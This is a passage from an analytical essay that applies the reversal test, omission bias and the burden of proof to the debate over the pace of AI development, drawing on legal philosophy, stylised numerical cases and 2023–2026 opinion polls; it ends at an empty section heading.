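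These errors may not cancel out. If ten companies could each launch a dangerous system, and each independently had an 80% chance of holding back, there would be about an 11% chance that all ten held back. A legislature reluctant to intervene would not stop a company that went ahead. Omission bias among both developers and legislators could therefore speed up AI development overall. The assumption of independence is too strong, though, because companies watch one another, and the largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within hours of Amodei's call.

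A developer's default can also change with the stage of the work. In 2026 OpenAI interrupted training, while Anthropic postponed a stage of training it had not begun. A manager with omission bias would probably find it easier to postpone than to interrupt, even if the two delays were equally long. If the experiments on social roles apply to officials, their duty to protect the public may weaken the bias.

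The wording of a law can determine whether omission bias makes regulators too strict or too lax. The forum post *Shifting the burden of proof* recommends treating AI developers like drug companies, which must test a product, report its risks and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Under that rule, a regulator who does nothing keeps the product off the market, so omission bias would make AI regulators too strict. If they could block a model only after finding a danger in it, doing nothing would allow its release, and the same bias would make them too lax.

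### Who has to prove what

Belrose opened her case against a moratorium by arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want to pause AI, because governments do not pause most new technologies. She would support such "heavy-handed government action" only if its benefits clearly and significantly outweighed its drawbacks. Her baseline is the way governments usually treat new technology.

Her opponents start from a world in which nobody has built the technology. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), complains that people in some circles treat its arrival as certain and discuss when it will come, how disruptive it will be and whether developers can make it do what people want. The post asks whether the rational course might be to wait until people are far more confident that it is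 safe. From this starting point, the companies are proposing a change and have to justify it.

The choice between these starting points matters only when the evidence is fairly balanced. Suppose whoever carries the burden of proof must show benefits at least twice as large as the losses. If supporters of a moratorium carry it, a moratorium that would prevent 120 units of harm and forgo 100 units of benefit fails the test, so development continues. If developers carry it, building offers 100 units of benefit for 120 of harm and also fails, so development stops. Who carries the burden determines the outcome whenever the moratorium's benefits are between half and twice its losses. People as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would put the ratio far above two, and someone who thinks the danger negligible would put it far below one half.

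Besides her argument about the burden of proof, Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely because safety researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, ending the pause could cause the sudden jump in capability that Barnett also feared, and research would move underground or to countries with weaker rules. If she is right about these effects, a moratorium is a mistake whichever option is treated as the default. The first reason is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because researchers now have much stronger models to study.

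Her comparison with other technologies is more open to attack. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)*, a reprint of Belrose's essay, replied that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe, and that anyone who thinks AI might cause one has already met most of the burden of proof. The first point is a good reason to doubt the comparison. The second goes too far, because supporters of a moratorium also need evidence that it would reduce the danger.

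Past practice gives each side some support. Companies in the United States sold asbestos, leaded petrol and the insecticide DDT for many years before the government restricted them. The country has required proof that new drugs are safe only since 1938, but few people today would want to return to the earlier rule. Waiting for evidence of harm works only when a government can withdraw the product afterwards, so developers of a system that could kill everyone have a special reason to bear the burden of proof. That reason does not apply to the many AI products that could do only limited damage, and a broad moratorium might stop those too.

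One way to test whether people have chosen a convenient baseline is to apply their principle to their own proposal. If opponents of a pause say that unusual measures need special justification, they must also justify building a machine far more intelligent than any person, since nobody has done that before. Supporters of a pause who want new and dangerous things proved safe in advance would have to prove that a global body with the power to enforce a pause is safe. Belrose feared that such a body would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, and its supporters could hardly prove otherwise before it existed.

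The choice of baseline is certainly deliberate in some cases. In 2023 one campaigner for an indefinite global pause listed as one benefit of demanding it that the debate would start from a world without the AI it would halt. People would then be less inclined to treat the expected gains from AI as something they stood to lose. The campaigner also thought this starting point more appropriate, so the tactic may have been sincere. More generally, a person's argument would look the same whether she chose the baseline to fit her conclusion or reached the conclusion because of the baseline.

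A burden of proof can have a better justification than a claim about which choice counts as doing nothing. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule think this rule makes sense if convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), they reject the explanation that a conviction is an act and an acquittal an omission, because a court that acquits someone has acted too. If a mistaken AI launch would likewise be much worse than a mistaken delay, developers should carry the burden of proof. Whether it would be depends on the size of the risk.

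### Whether a government can do nothing

Sunstein and Vermeule go further and argue that a government cannot excuse itself by saying it did not act. They make this argument about the death penalty, assuming a study's estimate that each execution prevents about 18 murders. Other researchers strongly dispute the estimate, but the argument about omissions does not depend on it.

They imagine officials choosing between two packages of policies against murder. Package A contains prison sentences and programmes to stop released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty to these. If B prevents more deaths than it causes, officials who choose A have chosen a policy under which more people die. This is true even if A is already the law and they leave it in place, because some policy on murder will always be in force.

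To show how strange the excuse would sound, they describe an absolute monarch who defines murder, sets the limits of self-defence and fixes the penalties. When her subjects kill one another, she claims a private person's freedom not to get involved. But her rules help determine how often people kill.

Sunstein and Vermeule consider three reasons why the distinction between acts and omissions might make sense for private individuals. Someone who harms others usually shows a worse character than someone who fails to help. A duty to help everyone would leave people little freedom. A legal system could hardly assess everything that each person fails to do. They think these reasons lose their force for governments. If citizens ask a minister to act against deaths at work, she cannot complain that they are invading her liberty, and her character matters little in judging the policy.

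Sunstein and Vermeule also answer two objections about murders that the state fails to deter. The first is that the state does not intend these deaths. They reply that intention becomes too faint to matter much morally when voters, legislators and judges make a decision together. The second is that the murderer's own decision comes between the policy and the death. They reply that people decide whether to kill partly in light of the penalties, so the government is not a bystander.

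The argument applies easily to AI. Let package A be the present rules and package B the same rules with a limit on how fast companies may improve their models. A legislature that keeps A gives companies the right to continue. Similarly, in another of Sunstein and Vermeule's examples, a court that rejects a homeowner's complaint about smoke gives the factory a right to pollute. Any disaster would also depend on a company's decision to launch, but the company makes that decision knowing what the law permits. Trump's public refusal of a slowdown is an even clearer case, since he considered the request and turned it down.

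Yet a legislature that adopts B is responsible for the patients who die waiting. Sunstein and Vermeule write that rejecting the distinction "only begins the analysis", and give the example of a highway project that will predictably kill some construction workers. A government may still build the road if it prevents more deaths than it causes, or if its other benefits are large enough. Under their argument, legislators cannot treat either package as free of responsibility, but this does not show which one is better.

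Carol Steiker, another law professor, replied in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required* (2005). She accepts that governments have special duties, but denies that a murder the state failed to deter is morally equivalent to an execution. In an execution the state kills on purpose, which she regards as a distinctive wrong. This objection is serious when applied to the death penalty, but it has much less force against a limit on AI development, because a legislature does not aim at anyone's death whether or not it adopts the limit.

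*Killing in Good Conscience* raises a different objection, that the same logic would justify any injustice by the state that promised to prevent more of the same. Decisions about AI could lead to such a case. Belrose quotes Yudkowsky's view that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Suppose a strike would kill 100 people and lower the chance of human extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. On average, that would save 82,000 people now alive, so a government that weighed acts and omissions equally would have a strong reason to attack, unless the strike risked a war. Sunstein and Vermeule need not accept this conclusion, since they discuss executing convicted murderers and the staff of a data centre are innocent. But they would need a further principle to rule out the strike, and a rule against killing the innocent would bring back part of the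 distinction between acts and omissions that they reject.

Their argument also assumes that the government's choice makes a difference. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligence, urged a Canadian parliamentary committee to help prevent its creation, according to openparliament.ca. He said acknowledging the risks would be a first step towards stigmatising and perhaps outlawing the work, and would open the way to negotiations. A Canadian ban alone could not stop companies in California or China, so it would probably prevent few deaths. Legislators who kept Canada's current rules would still have made a choice, but the choice with larger consequences is whether to press other governments for an agreement.

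## Both reversal tests applied to the pace of AI

Nobody appears to have published an application of either reversal test to the pace of AI. Bostrom and Ord meant their method for continuous quantities, and the rate at which AI capability advances is one. The answer patterns and cases below apply the method to that rate, using illustrative figures rather than estimates.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that capability rises by 10 points a year on some scale and that superintelligence is 30 points away. The tests don't need an exact unit, but people have to agree which of two paces is faster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has called on other companies to publish the perplexity of their pretraining, but this measure could mislead. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who thinks that the newest capabilities come mostly from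 training done after pretraining. If so, a company could leave its perplexity unchanged and still make its systems much more capable.

### Slightly slower or slightly faster

The simple test starts with two questions. Would the overall consequences be better or worse if capability rose by 9 points a year instead of 10? Would they be better or worse if it rose by 11? Superintelligence would arrive after three years and four months at the slower pace and after about two years and nine months at the faster one. The questions concern only results, so it helps to imagine that nobody forces the change and that, for example, investors put a little less or more money into AI.

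| If AI were slightly slower | If AI were slightly faster | What the person believes | What she has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Worse | The present pace is too fast | Nothing |
| Worse | Better | The present pace is too slow | Nothing |
| Worse | Worse | The present pace is better than any close to it | Why no small change would help |
| Better | Better | The present pace is worse than any close to it | Why both changes would help |

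People who want slower or faster AI development pass the reversal test, because their view doesn't come from attachment to the present pace. Their reasons may still be poor. Amodei, who wants companies to slow down, and Andreessen, who thinks any deceleration will cause deaths, can both pass even though at least one of them must be wrong.

Someone might think that either speeding up or slowing down AI would help, because it is now too fast for safety researchers to keep up and too slow for the United States to get well ahead of China. This view is coherent, but a quantity is as unlikely to be at the worst nearby value as at the best one. A person who simply likes change would also say that either would help. Bostrom and Ord's test doesn't cover this view, because it starts with someone who thinks a change would be bad.

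The test also requires people to say which pace they are comparing with today's. Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, says he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Ball expects AI progress to accelerate enormously and wants it to accelerate less, so he might say that 11 points a year would be better than 10 and 1,000 would be worse. That answer also passes the test, although a reader who knew only that he supported a slowdown would put him in the wrong row of the table.

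People who oppose both speeding AI up and slowing it down are the most likely to fail the tests. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a similar attitude among people who feared that AI could cause human extinction. In her experience, many of them thought it important not to speed AI up, yet dismissed or ignored proposals to slow it down. She warned that she had seen only a small part of a large community, and the 2026 letter shows that opinion has since shifted.

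Many of the reasons Grace heard against slowing AI were about how it could be done. People told her that a slowdown would mainly affect the United States and leave less careful developers in the lead, that the whole world could never coordinate, and that campaigning would alienate friends who worked in AI. Someone who accepts these reasons may still think slower AI would be better. If they would welcome a slowdown that happened by luck, they pass the test and only doubt that anyone can arrange one.

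Grace also suspected that arguing for slower AI can feel as if it needs more proof than pursuing one's own projects, because it means obstructing other people's. This reluctance to interfere resembles omission bias more than status quo bias. She noticed, too, an assumption that slowing a technology would be unprecedented, and replied that people often do it. Her example was strep A vaccines, which the FDA kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

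### Three defences of the present pace

Someone who rejects both a faster and a slower pace could argue that competition has already found a good one, because a company that moves too slowly loses customers and one that moves too fast sells faulty products. But competition produces the best pace only if companies collect the benefits of speed and pay for the harms, or if the benefits and harms they don't count happen to cancel out. Suppose a company would gain 5 units by going slightly faster but spend 5 on extra chips and staff, so it keeps its current pace. The extra speed would also give patients 2 units of benefit that the company cannot charge for, and expose other people to 3 units of risk that it does not pay for. Society would then do better with a slightly slower pace. If the benefit to patients were 4 units, a slightly faster pace would be better.

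*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, defends limits on speed because risk-seeking firms harm wider society. In its model, a regulator can use adaptive limits, which change over time, without knowing what the firm wants or how it learns about the danger. The paper concedes that "perhaps we are still some distance from warranting any policy action".

The number of competitors also affects the pace. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes a model in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, which makes development faster and a harmful outcome more likely. If real companies behave like this, today's pace depends partly on how many are competing, and that number has no obvious connection with the best pace for society. In the model, firms can also all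 prefer a slower and safer race but be unable to slow down alone. Their preference does not prove that a slower pace would be better for everyone, since companies may also prefer less competition because it saves them money.

A second defence is that changing the pace is disruptive. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, it moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and began to move more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Suppose a reorganisation like this loses 3 units of value and a slower pace is worth 1 unit a year more than the present one. The gains then make up for the loss after three years. So disruption is a good reason against frequent, brief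 changes of pace but a weaker one against a lasting change.

Keeping AI's present pace requires a society to adapt to new systems every year, whereas keeping people's intelligence or height as it is requires no adaptation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds it plausible that the costs of adapting rise with the speed of technological change. It mentions the China Shock, the disruption of labour markets by rapid growth in Chinese imports, which some economists think was worse because it was fast. Sudden advances would also leave less time for technical and social safeguards. If this is right, the costs of transition favour a slower pace than the present one.

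The third defence relies on risk. Suppose someone holds the following beliefs about the chance of catastrophe:

| Points of progress a year | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from other causes, including hostile states | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| 11 | 13% | 1% | 14% |

She has a good reason to reject both changes. But her conclusion depends on the other dangers rising steeply as soon as AI development slows, and on the danger from AI rising steeply as soon as development speeds up. If the other dangers rose only to 4% at the slower pace, the total would be 12% and slowing down would be better. If the danger from AI rose only to 11% at the faster pace, speeding up would be better.

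Evidence about China bears on the first of these beliefs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow and learn from American advances. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow. The article concludes that a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If so, a slight slowdown would increase the danger from rivals only gently, and the defender of today's pace would lack one of the two steep slopes she needs.

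The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that the world is safe if technology stays where it is. This criticism usually works against people who want to stop development, but it works equally well against people who treat the present pace as the cautious option. Every pace carries some danger, and uncertainty about all of them is no reason to prefer the one in the middle.

Intuition is also a poor guide to how the dangers combine. Grace built a simple model of two developers in which a misaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. One developer puts everything into speed. The other has a 50% chance of finishing first if it neglects safety completely, and no chance if it works only on safety. In the model, the second developer should go as slowly as possible, even though the situation sounds like one in which it should race. Half of its safety work also benefits its opponent,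 and the gain from a safer winner exceeds the loss from not winning. Grace says that the model probably isn't very good and that small changes to its assumptions can reverse the answer. She concludes only that it is not obvious whether faster or slower is better. A person who agrees with her and answers neither question hasn't failed the test, because that person isn't claiming that the present pace is best.

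### A chip shortage

The double test avoids arguing over each of these defences by imagining that the pace is about to change by itself.

A shortage of chips threatens to halve the pace of AI, from 10 points a year to 5. A government can prevent this with subsidies that double whatever the pace would otherwise be. Should it introduce them? A year later the shortage ends. The subsidies would now raise the pace to 20, and they will continue unless legislators repeal them. Should they? Someone who opposed the subsidies can answer the second question by supposing that the government introduced them anyway.

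The shortage would have to be severe. ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability needs several times as much computing power, so losing a share of it sets a developer back less than one might expect. Suppose every 10-point gain takes ten times as much computing power. Halving the supply once would then set a developer back only about 3 points, or less than four months of progress. To halve the pace, the shortage would have to cut the growth in computing power from tenfold a year to about threefold.

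A person who wants the subsidies introduced and then kept prefers 10 points a year to 5, and 20 to 10. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, she has a strong initial reason to want subsidies that double the pace today, when there is no shortage. If she opposes them, she has to point to a relevant difference between the two cases. The price might be one, since subsidies could be worth paying for when they avoid a large loss but not when they bring a smaller gain. This is Weidemann's objection to the test.

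A person who wants the subsidies introduced and later repealed prefers 10 points a year both times. The simple reversal test still applies to her, so she has to explain why 10 is better than a little more or a little less.

### A discovery that doubles the pace

The case also works in the other direction. Suppose a discovery is about to double the pace, from 10 points to 20, and a government can impose limits that halve whatever the pace would otherwise be. Should it impose them? A year later, the effect of the discovery fades because researchers have used up the easy improvements it made possible. The limits will now hold the pace down to 5 unless legislators lift them. Should legislators lift them?

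This case has a real counterpart, since the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fear that automated AI research could make capabilities advance faster than people can understand or control them. A doubling would be small compared with some forecasts. Hammond thinks full automation would bring an advance as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours instead of every three to six months, about 90 to 180 times faster. A doubling would also fall below the threshold in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which proposes that a company pause once AI could triple the pace of its software progress, unless it has specified protections in place.

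The next table gives the answers of five people to all four questions.

| What the person prefers | Introduce subsidies in the shortage? | Repeal them afterwards? | Limit the effect of the discovery? | Lift the limits afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Slower progress | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pace she is used to | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever needs no action | No | No | No | No |
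| No government interference with the pace | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The person who prefers slower progress chooses 10 points over 20 when the discovery arrives, and 5 over 10 when its effect fades. These choices give her a strong initial reason to want limits on AI now, even without a discovery. If she rejects this conclusion, she has to explain why limits she would keep in place are not worth introducing.

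The two biases lead to opposite answers in every case. A person attached to the familiar pace wants the government to act every time, while a person who dislikes acting accepts 5 points a year, then 20, then 20 again, then 5. The second person can hardly have a view about which pace is best. She may believe that a government should never interfere, but then she ought to want the subsidies repealed and the limits lifted.

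An opponent of interference has a better defence than the table shows. During a shortage, hospitals and car makers cannot have the chips that go to AI, so progress in AI uses up more of what other people need. The best pace may therefore be lower during the shortage. In Bostrom and Ord's story, the poison in the water does not change how useful intelligence is, so the story is a cleaner test than any real shortage would be.

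People could easily mix these answers. A voter might support the subsidies because patients will die if AI slows down, then support repealing them because 20 points a year is reckless. When the discovery arrives, she supports limits for the same reason. When its effect fades, she wants to keep the limits because the world has grown used to them and seems safer. She has preferred 10 points to 5 in the shortage and 5 points to 10 once the discovery's effect has faded. The slower pace looked like a loss in the shortage, but it looked normal under the limits.

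Her answers might be consistent if what matters to her is safety research. A shortage would leave safety researchers without enough computing power, whereas limits could exempt their work. But then the overall pace is not really her concern, and in the shortage she could have asked for subsidies for safety research alone.

Something similar may have happened in practice. If Amodei is right that AI development has accelerated since the summer of 2026, anyone who thought the pace was about right early that year and still thinks so in December has called two very different speeds about right. That could be reasonable if protections had improved just as quickly, but that person would need to say so.

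### How a rate differs from a level

In Bostrom and Ord's story, the poison has little lasting effect once gene therapy has brought people's intelligence back to 100, but the effect of a change in the rate of AI progress persists because progress accumulates.

If the government does nothing about a year-long chip shortage, the pace returns to 10 points a year afterwards, but superintelligence arrives six months late. To restore the original date, the pace would have to be 12.5 points a year for the next two years. A person who wants things to go on as before must choose between keeping the old pace and keeping the old date.

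After an unrestricted year of the discovery, by contrast, only 10 points remain. At the old rate, superintelligence would then arrive two years after the discovery. Restoring the original date would require a pace of 5 points a year for the next two years. Someone who allowed the unrestricted year and then wanted a pace below the original one might therefore look inconsistent, even though she is only trying to keep the original date.

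For the same reason, "slightly slower" in the simple test is ambiguous. A pace of 9 points this year and 11 next year brings capability to the same level after two years as a steady 10, while a permanent pace of 9 leaves it lower. Someone might see no point in slowing down and then rushing to catch up, or in rushing and then slowing down, yet strongly support a permanent reduction. Reversing a change in pace means reversing its whole path over time, and someone who has rejected only those two paths has not claimed that today's rate is best.

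The rate and the date also matter for different reasons. A later date means more people die waiting but researchers have longer to prepare, while a lower rate gives schools, regulators and employers more time between generations of systems. Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause before launch combines a faster rate now with a much slower one later. The test can handle this if people answer it separately for each period, since the best pace this year may not be best in five years.

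The simple test is also limited when the proposal is a total ban. A ban cuts the pace from 10 points to zero, and the matching change in the other direction raises it to 20. A person who rejects both only has to believe that the best pace is somewhere between zero and 20, which hardly needs explaining. Amodei rejects a pause and also thinks AI is advancing too fast, so his best pace lies between zero and today's. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees with him in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If the negotiations failed, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Both men pass the simple test, so it doesn't help decide between them.

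The simple reversal test would also stop working once a ban was in force. The pace could not go below zero, so the ban's supporters would have no opposite change to consider, and nobody could use the test to find out whether they had merely grown used to the ban. This is unfortunate because Barnett fears a ban that outlives its purpose. Critics would need other evidence, such as whether supporters could describe a discovery that would make them lift the ban.

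### Swapping the act and the omission

A person can pass both tests and still have omission bias. Someone who gives double weight to deaths that people cause may judge slower AI better and faster AI worse, even if slower AI would lead to more deaths. Her answers are consistent, but if the extra weight is an error, both are wrong.

Neither reversal test can reveal omission bias, because neither varies whether an outcome results from an act or an omission. A separate check could keep the outcomes the same and swap the act and the omission. For example, a company has finished a medical system that would save 1,000 patients this year but would also malfunction and kill some other people. The head of the company has to say how many such deaths she would accept. In one version, the system stays in the laboratory unless she launches it. In the other, it launches automatically at midnight unless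 she cancels it.

If she counts all deaths equally, she will accept up to 1,000 deaths from the system in both versions. If she counts deaths from her own acts twice, she will launch the system only if it would kill fewer than 500 people, because 500 deaths doubled equal the 1,000 patients she would otherwise allow to die. But she will cancel the automatic launch only if the system would kill more than 2,000, because she sees cancelling as causing 1,000 deaths and counts those twice. Her limit is four times as high in the second version. The square root of that ratio, two, is the weight she gives to deaths from her own acts.

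The same exchange works for superintelligence. We can ask someone who would refuse to launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone to suppose that superintelligence will arrive next year unless she stops it, with the same risk and benefits. If she refused because of the risk, she should want to stop it. If she would let it arrive, she may have refused in large part because launching was an act. The scenario is somewhat realistic, since according to Hammond no law explicitly prohibits a company from letting an automated research process run indefinitely and releasing whatever it produces.

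If a life-saving system is already running, a pause means switching it off, which is both an act and a change to the status quo. Someone who would keep a new system in the laboratory but would not switch off an identical one might therefore have either omission bias or status quo bias. A case in which a running system will stop tonight unless somebody renews its licence can separate the two, because letting it stop changes the status quo but requires no act.

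| | The system runs unless somebody acts | The system runs only if somebody acts |
|---|---|---|
| It is not yet running | It launches automatically at midnight | Somebody has to launch it |
| It is already running | Somebody has to switch it off | Its licence expires tonight unless somebody renews it |

A person who accepts more deaths in the left-hand column than in the right favours omissions, and one who accepts more in the lower row than in the upper favours the status quo. The comparison is fair only if the person believes the risks and benefits are the same in all four cases. In practice they would differ, because a system that has run for a year has a safety record and patients who have arranged their treatment around it.

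A difference between her answers would show an omission-commission asymmetry, but not that the asymmetry was an error. The check can still help separate a crude preference for inaction from the doctrine of doing and allowing. If the head of the company scheduled the automatic launch herself, she would start the harmful chain of events whether she pressed a button today or set a timer last week. Someone who followed Foot should therefore set about the same limit in both versions, while someone who merely dislikes acting would set a higher one for the timer.

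Supporters of faster AI can apply the same check to themselves. Many of them want governments to leave companies alone, which for a legislator is an omission. They could ask whether they would personally launch a superintelligence at the level of risk they want legislators to allow. Someone who would let others take a 5% chance of killing everyone, but would not take it herself, is judging the legislator's inaction more leniently than her own action.

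## What surveys show about the pace people want

AI researchers have answered a survey question close to the simple reversal test. In October 2023, Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked which speed of worldwide progress during the next five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". Respondents could therefore judge the pace itself without worrying that a slowdown would put a rival ahead. The table gives the answers from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

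| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Slightly more researchers wanted faster progress (38.4%) than slower (34.7%). The reversal test applies to the 26.9% who chose the current speed, because they chose neither a somewhat slower nor a somewhat faster pace. Some of them may pass it easily, since with only five options, a researcher who thought the best pace was 5% faster would probably have chosen the current speed too.

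The 26.9% share for the current speed is almost exactly halfway between the shares for somewhat slower and somewhat faster. This is mild evidence against a strong status quo bias about the rate, since researchers strongly attached to the present pace should have chosen it in larger numbers. The evidence is only mild because, without any bias, even fewer might have chosen the current speed.

AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 34% preferred faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. The share wanting much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%, but the total share wanting slower progress did not grow, so the share wanting somewhat slower progress must have fallen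 to about 25%.

Over the same period, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%. If preferences about pace followed estimates of risk, more researchers should have wanted to slow down, but the underlying shift in opinion may have been small. The mean estimate rose only from about 16% to 18%, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. Researchers also expected machines that outperform humans at every task to arrive sooner than before, and some may have expected larger benefits as well.

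Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract too many optimists about the field. The answers predate the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026, so a researcher who chose the current speed in 2024 was not endorsing the speed of late 2026.

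Newer surveys of researchers provide much weaker evidence. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Even if those 103 were a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly 10 points. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two articles may describe the same survey, since Sandle's figure also includes researchers who wanted to stop, which could explain why it is higher.

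### What the American public answers

American pollsters usually ask whether AI is advancing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has the largest of the recent samples. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the newest figures, from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. YouGov asked a similar question for The Economist in July. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of a January poll by Fox News, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the poll's sample.

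| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 1,559 adult citizens | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Published 8 October | US adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

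The share of people who think the pace is about right is smallest in the two polls where many were unsure or gave no answer. In Pew's poll, 16% chose "not sure" and 19% said the pace was right. In the Fox News poll, almost everyone gave an opinion, and 33% said the pace was right. The polls differ in other ways, but people without an opinion may choose the middle answer when they have no easy way to say they are unsure. Some people who appear to support the present pace may therefore have no preference for it.

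The majority who say AI is moving too fast pass the simple reversal test, because they want a slower pace than the current one. Their answer could still come from an attachment to today's level of AI or to a world without superintelligence.

"Too fast" can also refer to deployment. The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. A pause in training stronger models might do little for Theusch if companies kept putting existing systems into trucks.

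If people judged the pace by their own chances of survival, the young should want slower AI more often than the old, since healthy young people lose least by waiting for new medicine. The evidence is mixed. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. But in a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. A 2025 Axios Harris poll also found older people more cautious, with 91% of baby boomers preferring a slower, more careful approach, compared with 74% of the youngest adults.

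### How the wording shapes the answer

An Axios Harris poll asked whether companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, or advance quickly despite potential errors. Overall, 77% chose the careful approach, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The question included the harm that speed can do but left out patients who might die during a delay. Fewer people might favor caution if they had to choose between releasing treatments sooner with some errors and avoiding errors while some patients died waiting.

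Advocacy groups that favour caution have found similar majorities. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. These figures are close to AP-NORC's in 2026, so the institute's involvement may not have distorted them much. Its poll of 1,040 Americans in June 2024 used more loaded wording. Respondents chose between "a careful controlled approach", which the question linked to keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

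A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults in a YouGov survey of 16–18 September wanted to stop AI completely, although people tended to favour slowing it. If Barnett is right that developers may be unable to prove safety for decades, pausing until they do might amount to stopping. The difference in support may reflect the wording, but the polls were also about a year apart and one asked only about advanced AI.

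Most people in the CBS News survey also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. This is consistent with wanting slower AI if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough to give some up. Gallup similarly found in 2025 that Americans favoured US advances in AI and also gave priority to keeping rules on safety and data security. Public polls seldom specify whether other countries would slow down, whereas AI Impacts told researchers that every project would change speed equally. This may partly explain why about a third of researchers wanted faster progress, while 2% to 8% of the public thought AI was moving too slowly. Researchers also know more about the technology and have careers that depend on it, and the gap alone doesn't show which group judges better.

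### Reasons that a poll does not record

Suppose two voters tell a pollster that AI is advancing too fast. One thinks a two-year delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and has taken into account the patients who would die because new treatments came later. The other dislikes new things and has never thought about those patients. The pollster records the same answer for both, so the poll result would be the same whichever kind of voter made up the majority.

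Many Americans who want slower AI progress expect AI to help medicine. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research over the next ten years, and 16% expected a negative one. In Pew's February poll, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. If both samples represent the country, at least 20% of adults must hold both opinions, because the two figures add up to 120%. The critics' claim that people who want slower AI are unaware of its medical promise is then wrong about at least a fifth of the public. But someone can expect better medicine without noticing that a delay would lead to deaths.

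### An experiment on defaults and deaths

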